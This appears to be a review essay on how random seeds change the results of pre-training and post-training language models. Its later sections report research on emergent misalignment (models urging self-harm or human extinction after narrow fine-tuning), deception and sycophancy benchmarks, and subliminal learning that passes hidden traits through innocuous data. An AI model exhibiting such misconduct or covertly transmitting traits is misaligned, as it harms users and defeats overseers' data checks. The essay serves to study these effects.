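Jordan's *On the variance of neural network training with respect to test sets and distributions* (2024) argues that repeated training runs of standard image classifiers differ noticeably in accuracy on a particular test set but hardly at all over the whole population of images the test set came from. If so, much of the apparent variation between runs comes from the limited size of the test set, which is a reason to discount small differences in score.

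A made-up test of 1,000 questions shows how this can happen. Suppose that every model from some recipe gets 400 of the questions right and 200 wrong, and that each of the other 400 comes out right in half of all training runs, independently of the rest. The average score is 60 percent, and the standard deviation between runs is 10 questions, or 1 percentage point. If the test has the same mix of questions but a different length, the spread changes:

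| Questions in the test | Standard deviation of the score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 |

In this example, all the runs are equally good. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the best score has picked one that scored highest by luck, and its advantage will disappear on new questions.

Two of these models disagree on half of the uncertain questions, or 20 percent of the whole test, however long the test is. A developer can therefore forecast the next model's average score quite accurately but cannot predict whether it will answer a particular uncertain question correctly.

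Noisy tests may also explain some apparent differences in character. The PolyPythias models varied a lot on tests of gender bias. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to the tests, some of which are small or contain poor questions, but they did not check that explanation.

Jordan's argument is weaker when the test differs from the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues accept in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) that random variation may be benign on familiar kinds of data, but they cite earlier work in which performance on unfamiliar data varied widely between training runs. Test noise also doesn't explain a run whose training breaks down.

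### Two training runs that broke down

To find unusual runs, van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's final accuracy with that of the other models of its size, on the four sets of questions where all models beat guessing. They flagged any result more than two standard deviations from the average. This is a rough rule, and they say a formal statistical test would have needed more tasks. Only two models were flagged, those with 410 million weights and seeds 3 and 4. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

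Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. None of the forty runs at the smaller sizes had such failures, so a developer who had tested the recipe only at those sizes would have had no warning.

The researchers then looked for signs of instability in the weights themselves. At every checkpoint they computed summary statistics, such as the overall size of the weights and how unevenly the layers stretch their inputs in different directions. They fed these to a hidden Markov model, which represents a process as moving between a few unobserved states, and used it to infer the most likely state at each checkpoint. The model had five states, and they call each run's sequence of states a training map.

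Stable runs went through the states in order and never returned to an earlier one. The two bad runs entered one of the states too early, skipped the next, and later went back to an earlier state. When they went back, their performance dropped steeply and the stretching became much less uneven. In hindsight, both runs had departed from the normal sequence long before their test scores showed it.

This was much harder to use as an early warning. The researchers counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used the counts to predict its final accuracy. For the ten largest models, this method accounted for 99 percent of the variation in accuracy, but a formula that uses five counts and is fitted to only ten runs can score very well just by separating two extreme failures from eight similar successes. For models with 160 million weights, where no run failed, the same method accounted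 for 3 percent.

States learned from the 31-, 70- and 160-million-weight models worked almost as well on the largest models, at 96 to 97 percent, but states learned from the 14-million-weight models reached only 18 percent. Even in this test, the formula that turned states into accuracy was fitted using the largest models' final scores. When the researchers used only part of a training run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction, so a developer would have to pay for 84 percent of the run before getting one.

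### How runs converge and diverge

Multiple-choice answers hide most of what a language model computes, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared those probabilities directly, using five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of text held back from training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

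$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $s$. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives two candidates 90 and 10 percent and the other gives them 50 percent each, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

They found four phases:

| Training steps | What the predictions reflect | Agreement between seeds |
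|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing: all tokens get similar probabilities | Roughly constant |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is in general | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | The first use of context | Falls sharply |
| From 2,000 | Growing use of context, including patterns seen earlier in the text | Rises slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

The models kept improving throughout, including in the third phase, when they were becoming less alike. This is possible because models can improve on different things. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of 1 percent in each of two sentences. One model then raises that probability to 90 percent in the first sentence, and the other does so in the second. Both have improved, but they now disagree on both sentences.

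The models came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as articles and pronouns, but diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the finished models agreed less than the untrained ones, which agree only because they all spread their probabilities almost evenly. A forecast based on other models trained by the same recipe should therefore be more reliable for a new model's grammar than for the rarer names and terms it produces.

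Larger models moved back towards each other faster. One of the five runs at 410 million weights was seed 3, which had broken down, so the comparison may understate how well healthy runs of that size agree. This slow convergence is consistent with the flat kappa that van der Wal and colleagues found, because two models' probabilities can move closer together while their top choices remain different.

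Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERT, the older kind of language model that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned. No MultiBERT checkpoints exist from the first two phases. Pythia's learning rate was still warming up during the fastest changes, so the exact timing may be specific to this recipe.

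### Initial weights and data order

A new PolyPythias seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, also changed them one at a time. They mainly wanted to get the best model from a limited amount of text, and one of their methods was to train several models with different seeds and average their raw next-token scores. The gain from averaging indicates how much the models differ, as in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues.

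Averaging models trained by the same recipe lowered the loss considerably, so models with nearly equal losses had evidently learned partly different things. For models of 300 million weights trained on 200 million tokens, the researchers' fitted curve gives a single model a loss of about 3.6. They estimate that averaging ever more such models would bring the loss down to 3.34, while making a single model ever larger would bring it down only to 3.43. An average of three models was already below 3.43. Chance had little effect on the estimated limits, which moved by at most 0.02 across three seeds.

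Kim and colleagues report that changing either the initial weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of changing both. This fits Summers and Dinneen's single-bit experiment. So fixing the data order but not the initial weights would not produce closely matched models.

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed a theory for why averaging the outputs of several networks works so well. Data often contain several features that are each enough for a correct answer, such as a cat's ears and whiskers in a picture. A single network tends to learn one of them, and chance affects which. A network that learned only the ears may fail on a picture that hides them.

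The setting was unusual, though, because these models made 16 passes over the same small body of text and had more weights than training tokens. The PolyPythias models, by comparison, trained on about 300 billion tokens. Either source of chance may be enough in other settings too, but the size of the gain probably depends on how scarce the data are.

### Abilities that appear in some runs only

Whole abilities, as well as individual answers, can depend on the seed. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly once models reach a certain size. Some researchers think that larger models cross a real threshold, while others think that the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for almost-right answers. Zhao and colleagues propose that the jumps are real for individual models, but that what changes with size is the chance that a training run succeeds.

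Researchers trained small networks of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. Above a certain size, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs solving most of the longer sums and others very few. As networks grew further, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, and so did the accuracy of those runs, but the most common result jumped abruptly from failure to success.

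Suppose a failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores 90, and the chance of success rises smoothly over six model sizes. Two laboratories that each train one model per size might get these results:

| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 36 | 0 | 90 |
| 4 | 60% | 54 | 90 | 0 |
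| 5 | 80% | 72 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 95% | 85.5 | 90 | 90 |

Laboratory A would report that the ability emerges at size 4. Laboratory B would report an ability that appears, vanishes and comes back. Nothing special happens at size 4 in either case. With these chances, 55 percent of such series show a single clean jump from 0 to 90, and the size at which it occurs is due to chance. Using the same seed at every size would not help, because a seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes.

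These experiments still showed a real threshold. In a second task, which required counting through longer sequences than in training, single-layer networks failed at every seed and width, despite nearly perfect accuracy on sequences of the training length. But the minimum size at which any run could succeed was well below the size at which most runs did. Anyone who trains one model per size could therefore conclude that models of a given size can't learn an ability that one run in five would learn.

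Counting the successful runs also showed that the chance of success can fall as networks get larger. Over part of the range, wider networks did worse on average because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs got better with width.

Test noise cannot explain the two clusters in the addition task, because the test had 64,000 sums, which limits the noise to about 0.2 percentage points under the assumptions of the earlier example. All-or-nothing scoring is a more serious concern, since one wrong digit makes a whole 40-digit answer count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly as a model improves, and the clusters remained.

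#### Two rules that fit the same training data

In another experiment, the networks learned to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could get this result by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Only the main-clause rule is correct for English, but every question in the training data fitted both rules.

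The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for which the two rules produce different questions. A model that follows the main-clause rule scores 100 percent, and one that follows the other rule scores 0. Both score about 100 percent on sentences like those in training. The two-weight model of the previous section behaved the same way.

With one mixture of training sentences and 80 seeds, most six-layer networks scored 100 percent and some scored 0. Three-layer networks clustered around 70 percent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. The larger networks were therefore more consistent individually, but they differed more from one another, so it was harder to predict what the next training run would do.

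#### Partly reset language models

Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from pre-trained language models in the Qwen2.5 family. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

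For the version with half a billion weights, the outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions in the training data. At 5 percent, most models scored close to 0. At 10 percent, there were two clusters, one near 0 and the other at 25 percent or more, which is the score for random guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 models were around or above the guessing level. The version with 1.5 billion weights was reliably at or above that level with the 10 percent mixture. (The main text gives 80 seeds for the larger model too, but an appendix gives 20.)

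A score of 0 on a test where guessing earns 25 percent means the model isn't giving valid answers. The seeds here differed mainly in whether the model had relearned the format. That makes this a weaker case than addition or grammar, although the clusters also appeared in the models' losses, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster.

Partial resetting may also distort the amount of variation. The models shared nearly all of their pre-trained weights, which could make them more alike than models trained separately from scratch. But developers don't normally destroy a model's output layer and rebuild it with a small amount of data, and doing so may create failures that ordinary training would not.

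### The attention patterns behind sudden abilities

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the internals of models at the moment an ability appeared. Attention is the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier tokens. At each position, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on a weighted average of their information. A model has many heads (144 in the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia), and each can learn a different pattern of weights.

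The researchers used the same ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes. In one task, the model saw a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, and had to supply the missing one. They counted the ability as present if the right token was the most probable, and looked for the first saved checkpoint where this happened. At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten models at each size learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Even among models of the same size, the ability appeared at very different points in training, and for a given example the probability of the right token rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

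They then tested whether attention caused the jump:

1. They took the first checkpoint that could do the task and the one just before it, which could not.
2. They ran both on the same text and recorded the attention weights of every head in the later checkpoint.
3. They inserted one head's recorded attention weights into the earlier checkpoint, left everything else in it unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.
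4. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effect and inserted the recorded weights of several of them at once.

This recovered most of the gap between the checkpoints. No single head was enough. In the copying task, for example, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the part of the earlier string that had to be copied. The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready before the ability appeared, but the model had not yet learned where in the text to attend.

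This test is somewhat circular, since the researchers chose the heads for their effect on a text and then measured their combined effect on the same text. They did check whether different examples of the copying task relied on the same heads. In seven of the 410-million-weight models, two examples shared on average 6 of their top 16 heads, between four and five times the overlap expected by chance. But the overlap ranged from 10 heads in one model to 2 in another, so heads chosen using one example were not always a good choice for another.

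#### Why the search takes a random amount of time

Artificial tasks show why a model can make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. In one, the model saw 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the third. An attention head that attends to only two of the right positions is therefore no more useful for predicting the answer than one that attends to none.

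The researchers found that patterns using about half of the 16 positions were the hardest to learn, and those using only one or all of them were the easiest. This matches the number of possible patterns of each size, since there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 positions out of 16 and 560 ways to choose 3, but only one way to choose all 16. Models with different seeds also learned the 16 outputs in different orders and at different times.

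When the researchers nudged every head towards the correct positions, the delay almost disappeared. One version that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps now trained fully in under 1,000. Models with more heads also learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suspect this is because each head searches separately, so more heads give more chances of finding the pattern. This could explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably.

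The account covers elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether it extends to more sophisticated abilities. The account explains why the time at which an ability appears is random, but it doesn't let anyone predict that time for a given run.

Some stages of learning repeat from seed to seed. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models unfinished sentences to complete. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone, who should be Mary. Early in training, the models gave the repeated name, John, a higher probability than Mary. In nine further PolyPythias runs with 160 million weights, accuracy fell below chance every time, with an average low of 27.7 percent. In the models they examined more closely, attention heads that copy the repeated name became active before a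 head that suppresses it. A developer could reasonably expect the next run of this recipe to make the same temporary mistake.

### Repeated runs of larger models

Larger models should be more alike in simple abilities, judging by the faster convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found and the higher success rates in the addition and copying tasks. But each increase in size may also allow some runs to learn harder abilities that others don't. The grammar experiment and the two broken runs show that a larger model can also be less predictable in other ways. Experiments on small models can't determine whether these effects make a commercial system more or less predictable overall.

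Few researchers have repeated training runs for models with more than a billion weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project in which Madaan and colleagues trained ten models of the Llama-2-7B design, with 7 billion weights each, on 210 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues did not release the checkpoints, so other researchers cannot search them for the kinds of differences found in PolyPythias.

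In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested whether 500 steps of training on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improve a language model that then trains on ordinary data. Baherwani and colleagues had tried the same idea on 160-million-weight models with four seeds, and the bracket training tended to make some abilities appear earlier. At 3 billion weights, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it raised the average test score by 1.3 points. Only artificial tasks that made the model better at retrieving distant information led to better scores, which is at least compatible with the idea that learning where to look is the bottleneck.

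A gain of 1.3 points is small enough for luck in a training run to matter. The researchers used three seeds for only two configurations, the 3-billion-weight model with and without the bracket training, on one mixture of data. They ran every other configuration once and called a gain there stable if it exceeded its own standard deviation over the second half of training. That standard deviation measures how much the gain fluctuates within one pair of runs, so the test can miss a difference that another seed would reveal.

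This is understandable, given how much computing each run takes. Training one 3-billion-weight model on 21 billion tokens took almost three days on 16 specialised chips. But three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for their standard deviation extends from about half to six times the measured value. Three runs are also likely to miss an occasional failure. If one run in five breaks down, as happened among the largest PolyPythias models, there is a 51 percent chance that none of the three will.

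## Whether post-training repeated with another seed yields the same conduct

Repeating post-training with another seed can change how strongly a model shows a behaviour, and in a few measured cases it reverses the behaviour. Behaviour that the training examples demonstrate many times seems to vary much less. Post-training takes less compute to repeat than pre-training, since every run can start from the same finished base model, but most studies that have repeated it used only two to five seeds.

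### Many models that fit the same data

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named the underlying problem underspecification. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Developers can't tell these models apart with the usual tests, so chance decides which one they get. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more in a stress test on pixelated ones, which were deliberately different from the training data. The networks that learned two different grammar rules from the same sentences show the same problem in language.

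Post-training leaves less room for chance, because the runs share their pre-trained weights. The seed still determines the order of the examples and often the initial values of an adapter. Many of the studies below use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so their product is zero and every run begins with exactly the base model's behaviour. But the first adjustments to $B$ depend on $A$, so they differ from seed to seed.

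### Refusals and harmful answers

Fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested five seeds per setting and found that harmfulness rose substantially above the base model's level in every case, though the size of the increase was less predictable. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 after four epochs on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Part of that spread probably comes from the random sampling of answers, which added to the variation whenever the temperature was above zero.

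For refusals, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes applied to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. These were the largest gaps between seeds at any matched point in 12 epochs of training:

| Behaviour | Largest gap between seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 2.3 |
| Refusals of political requests | 4.1 |
| Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous | 8.0 |

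Each figure is the largest gap among about 35 comparisons, so the typical gap was smaller. But results from two seeds give little indication of how much a third might differ. A gap of 2 percentage points can also be more serious when the behaviour is rare. If one model gives unsafe answers to 0.5 percent of harmful requests and the other to 2.5 percent, the second does so five times as often.

### Biases that change direction

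A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether language models get such biases from pre-training, fine-tuning data or chance. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and scored the resulting models on 32 biases.

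Most of the biases had 1,000 test cases, made from 200 scenarios in five variants each. Each case paired a neutral question with one containing something that might sway the answer. The score is the normalised difference between the model's two answers. It runs from −1 to 1, where positive values mean the bias expected in humans and negative values mean the reverse. These are some of the scores for models trained on the data normally used with them:

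| Model and measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, extra weight on negative information | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| T5, favouring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, judging valid arguments by believability | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| OLMo, accuracy on MMLU | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
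| T5, accuracy on MMLU | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The three OLMo models can't be told apart by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but one leans towards the status quo and the other two lean strongly against it. This difference is too large to be explained by the limited number of questions. Even if the five variants of each scenario added no information, the standard error of a score would be at most about 0.07.

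Across the two models, such reversals occurred in seven of the 64 combinations of model and bias, with one seed scoring at least 0.10 and another −0.10 or lower. The contrast with MMLU is also partly due to averaging, because the overall MMLU score combines many subjects. When Itzhak and colleagues compared the biases with scores on 17 separate groups of subjects, the biases varied only slightly more than those scores.

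#### Swapping the fine-tuning data

To separate pre-training from fine-tuning, they then trained each model on the other's data as well, again with three seeds. OLMo's usual data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, and T5's, Flan, consists of single questions and answers. If the biases came from the fine-tuning data, models trained on the same data should have similar biases whatever their base model. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points:

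| How the models are grouped | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models that shared a base model were more alike than models that shared fine-tuning data. The same was true of six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama-2 and Mistral. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of the biases. The pattern seems sound, but "main source" is too strong. Models with the same base were only 11 percent closer together than models with different bases, so most of the distance remains even between models that share a base, and chance contributes to it. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training data.

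The study also offers a direct test of forecasting. The researchers averaged each bias over their three runs and compared the averages with the biases of the official fine-tuned models. The correlations were 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the averages accounted for about a quarter and a third of the variation, respectively. The official models used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and T5's used far more data, so a repetition that changed only the seed might be easier to forecast.

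### A noise floor for fine-tuning

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to write out their reasoning in Greek. For several weeks they compared datasets and recipes by the scores of single runs. Then they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-weight Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and tested it at temperature zero:

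| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points between the best and the worst seed was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had inferred from a single run, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They call this spread the noise floor, the difference that appears when a developer changes only the seed. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These numbers are rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs.

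The language of the reasoning, in contrast, did not change with the seed. Before fine-tuning, the model did not reason in Greek in any of 1,000 trials. Afterwards, the median reasoning text was entirely Greek at all three seeds, and the median length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos caution that the share of Greek was at its maximum and could hardly vary, so the stable length is better evidence of consistency across seeds.

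Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which parts of a model's conduct will repeat. The rate of leaving out a final line that the user asked for ranged from 3 to 41 percent, while the choice of language did not vary. Underspecification may explain the difference, because tens of thousands of training examples demonstrated reasoning in Greek, whereas the data may have determined the requested answer format less tightly. Nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

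### Reinforcement learning that changes sign

A model that writes out its reasoning gives an honest account of a decision only if the reasoning plays some part in it. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied this in Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. They measured the model's dependence on its own reasoning in three steps:

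1. They cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how often the decision changed.
2. They replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length and counted again.
3. They subtracted the first rate from the second.

For the original model, the rates were 27.7 and 40.3 percent, a gap of 12.6 points. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions than replacing it with filler did, so the content of the reasoning had some influence. Comparing the shortened reasoning only with the full text would have exaggerated that influence, because any disruption of the format made the model more likely to speak.

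They then trained the model by reinforcement learning. One reward paid only for correct decisions, and another added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. Each was run with three seeds, with these resulting gaps:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

The bonus raised dependence on reasoning by 18 points with seed 2 but lowered it by almost 5 points with seed 3, so a researcher who ran only one of these seeds could have reported either an increase or a decrease.

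All six gaps, including the negative one, were statistically significant on their own. Gaps with opposite signs can each be significant because more trials on one model don't measure the variation between models. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that researchers comparing rewards should count training runs, not test questions, as their observations.

The training method may have made chance especially important here. For each conversation, the model generated eight attempts, and the algorithm reinforced those that received a higher reward than the group's average. If all eight received the same reward, as happened in roughly 15 of every 16 groups, the model learned nothing from that conversation. Since each training step used 16 conversations, only about one per step changed the model, and which one depended partly on random sampling. Mendi and Bent report these numbers to explain why accuracy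 stopped improving, but they would also help explain why the runs diverged.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a narrow flaw in the training data can produce much broader misconduct, which is called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. This matters for prediction because testing the model's programming would not reveal the broader misconduct.

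Training GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field repeatedly produces broad misconduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the model on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each dataset. Bad advice in every field led to misconduct on 44 unrelated questions, while good advice in the same fields did not. They also found an internal pattern, which they call a toxic persona, that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misconduct in the fine-tuned models. If separate runs keep producing the same internal change, the broad outcome should be fairly predictable for this model.

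Conduct under a new seed is harder to predict for other recipes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o and tested for it with several seeds on 12 open models of 8 to 671 billion weights. Only 2 of the 12 showed it consistently across seeds, and larger models were more susceptible. The other ten may include models that never showed it as well as models that showed it for some seeds, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Still, a single misaligned run is weak evidence about the next run of the same recipe.

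*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small features of the data matter too. At first, a few good examples appeared to correct misaligned models almost at once. After the researchers removed a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models could again move back and forth between good and bad conduct. Unless a repetition uses the same examples in the same form, a different outcome may be due to the data rather than the seed.

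#### Predicting which questions go wrong

Some of the variation is predictable before fine-tuning begins. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) gave models 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful matters. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a question, and summarised each set by how strongly it pointed in 150 random directions. A simple statistical model used these summaries to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be after narrow fine-tuning. On questions not used to fit it, the statistical model explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation.

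This forecast concerns differences between questions, so a developer could use it to decide which topics to test first, but not to predict whether the next seed will produce a worse model.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to that in another experiment in the same study. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for runs that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful cases, and the apparent differences shrank as they added test questions. For this model and dataset, learning the advice brought broader misconduct under every schedule they tried. Changing the schedule is different from changing the seed, but this result counts against the idea that a lucky run can easily avoid the problem.

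#### One seed per condition

Many studies have no way to detect seed variation. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, running each combination once with a single seed. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misconduct could differ greatly in the kinds they showed, with one deceiving more, for example, and another flattering more.

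They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, using the same seed. The shared seed gives both runs the same initial adapter, but they train on different answers from the first step, and another seed might produce a different gap between them. The argument that training randomness can't explain the difference between a bad model and its control is therefore too strong. The large effects probably don't come from the seed, since the controls showed almost no misconduct. The detailed profiles are less certain, because if seeds shift individual kinds of misconduct as much as they shifted individual biases in OLMo and T5, some of the differences between profiles would disappear in a second run.

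### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The same fine-tuning data can affect two base models differently for reasons that aren't visible in the data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that did not fit the number format. Then they fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl far more often than before. A student may also pick up a related trait instead of the original one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes teachers with a favourite colour whose students often became more likely to name related colours.

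In the control experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave the numbers to students built on different base models, and the trait generally failed to pass. This counts against the explanation that the numbers contain hidden references to owls, since any capable student should pick those up. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers also destroyed the effect.

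Their mathematical argument explains why shared starting weights help. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and that acquiring the trait moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some unrelated input respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output on that input then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, with squared error and learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

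$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's step came from training on the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step improves its performance on the trait or leaves it unchanged.

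The two-weight model from earlier shows that copying the same answer can move two students' other answers in opposite directions if the students start with different weights. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and learns to answer 2 to the input (1, 1), which moves its weights to (1, 1). It then answers 1 to the unrelated input (1, 0). A student that starts at (0, 0) and copies only this answer ends at (1, 0), and its answer to (1, 1) rises from 0 to 1, towards the teacher's 2. A student that starts at (3, 0) and copies the same answer also ends at (1, 0), but its answer to (1, 1) falls from 3 to 1.

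The proof covers only a single small step and a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher just had an instruction in its context. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work that narrows this gap between the proof and the experiment. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations closely imitates the effect of the teacher's instruction, and the student learns something similar during fine-tuning.

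Researchers disagree about whether a teacher and student must share starting weights for a trait to transfer between them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that they must, because the trait passes through accidental features of a particular network. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that varied the initial weights, data order, training text, model size and architecture, and concludes that teacher and student need not share any of them. The proof is consistent with this because it shows only that shared weights are sufficient. The direct experimental evidence now counts against a strict requirement, though transfer may still be easier between closely related models.

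A developer who repeats post-training could be falsely reassured when the runs agree. All the runs start from one base model, so a trait hidden in the data could appear in every run, and someone reading the data would find nothing wrong.

### How strong the evidence is

It is well established that changing the post-training seed can change how open models behave. The reversed biases are too large to be test noise, and in the Greek experiment the rate at which models ignored formatting instructions changed more than tenfold with sampling switched off.

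There is much less evidence that a new seed often turns a well-behaved model into a harmful one. The largest reversals were in the biases of fairly weak models and in a specialised measure of reasoning. Rates of refusals and unsafe answers, which matter more to users, mostly differed by a few points between seeds, and harmfulness rose after fine-tuning at every seed.

As with repeated pre-training, however, a few runs can easily miss an exception. Even if five runs all produce the same conduct, a developer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 45 percent of seeds would produce different conduct. If one seed in twenty led to serious misconduct, it would go undetected in nearly all of these studies.

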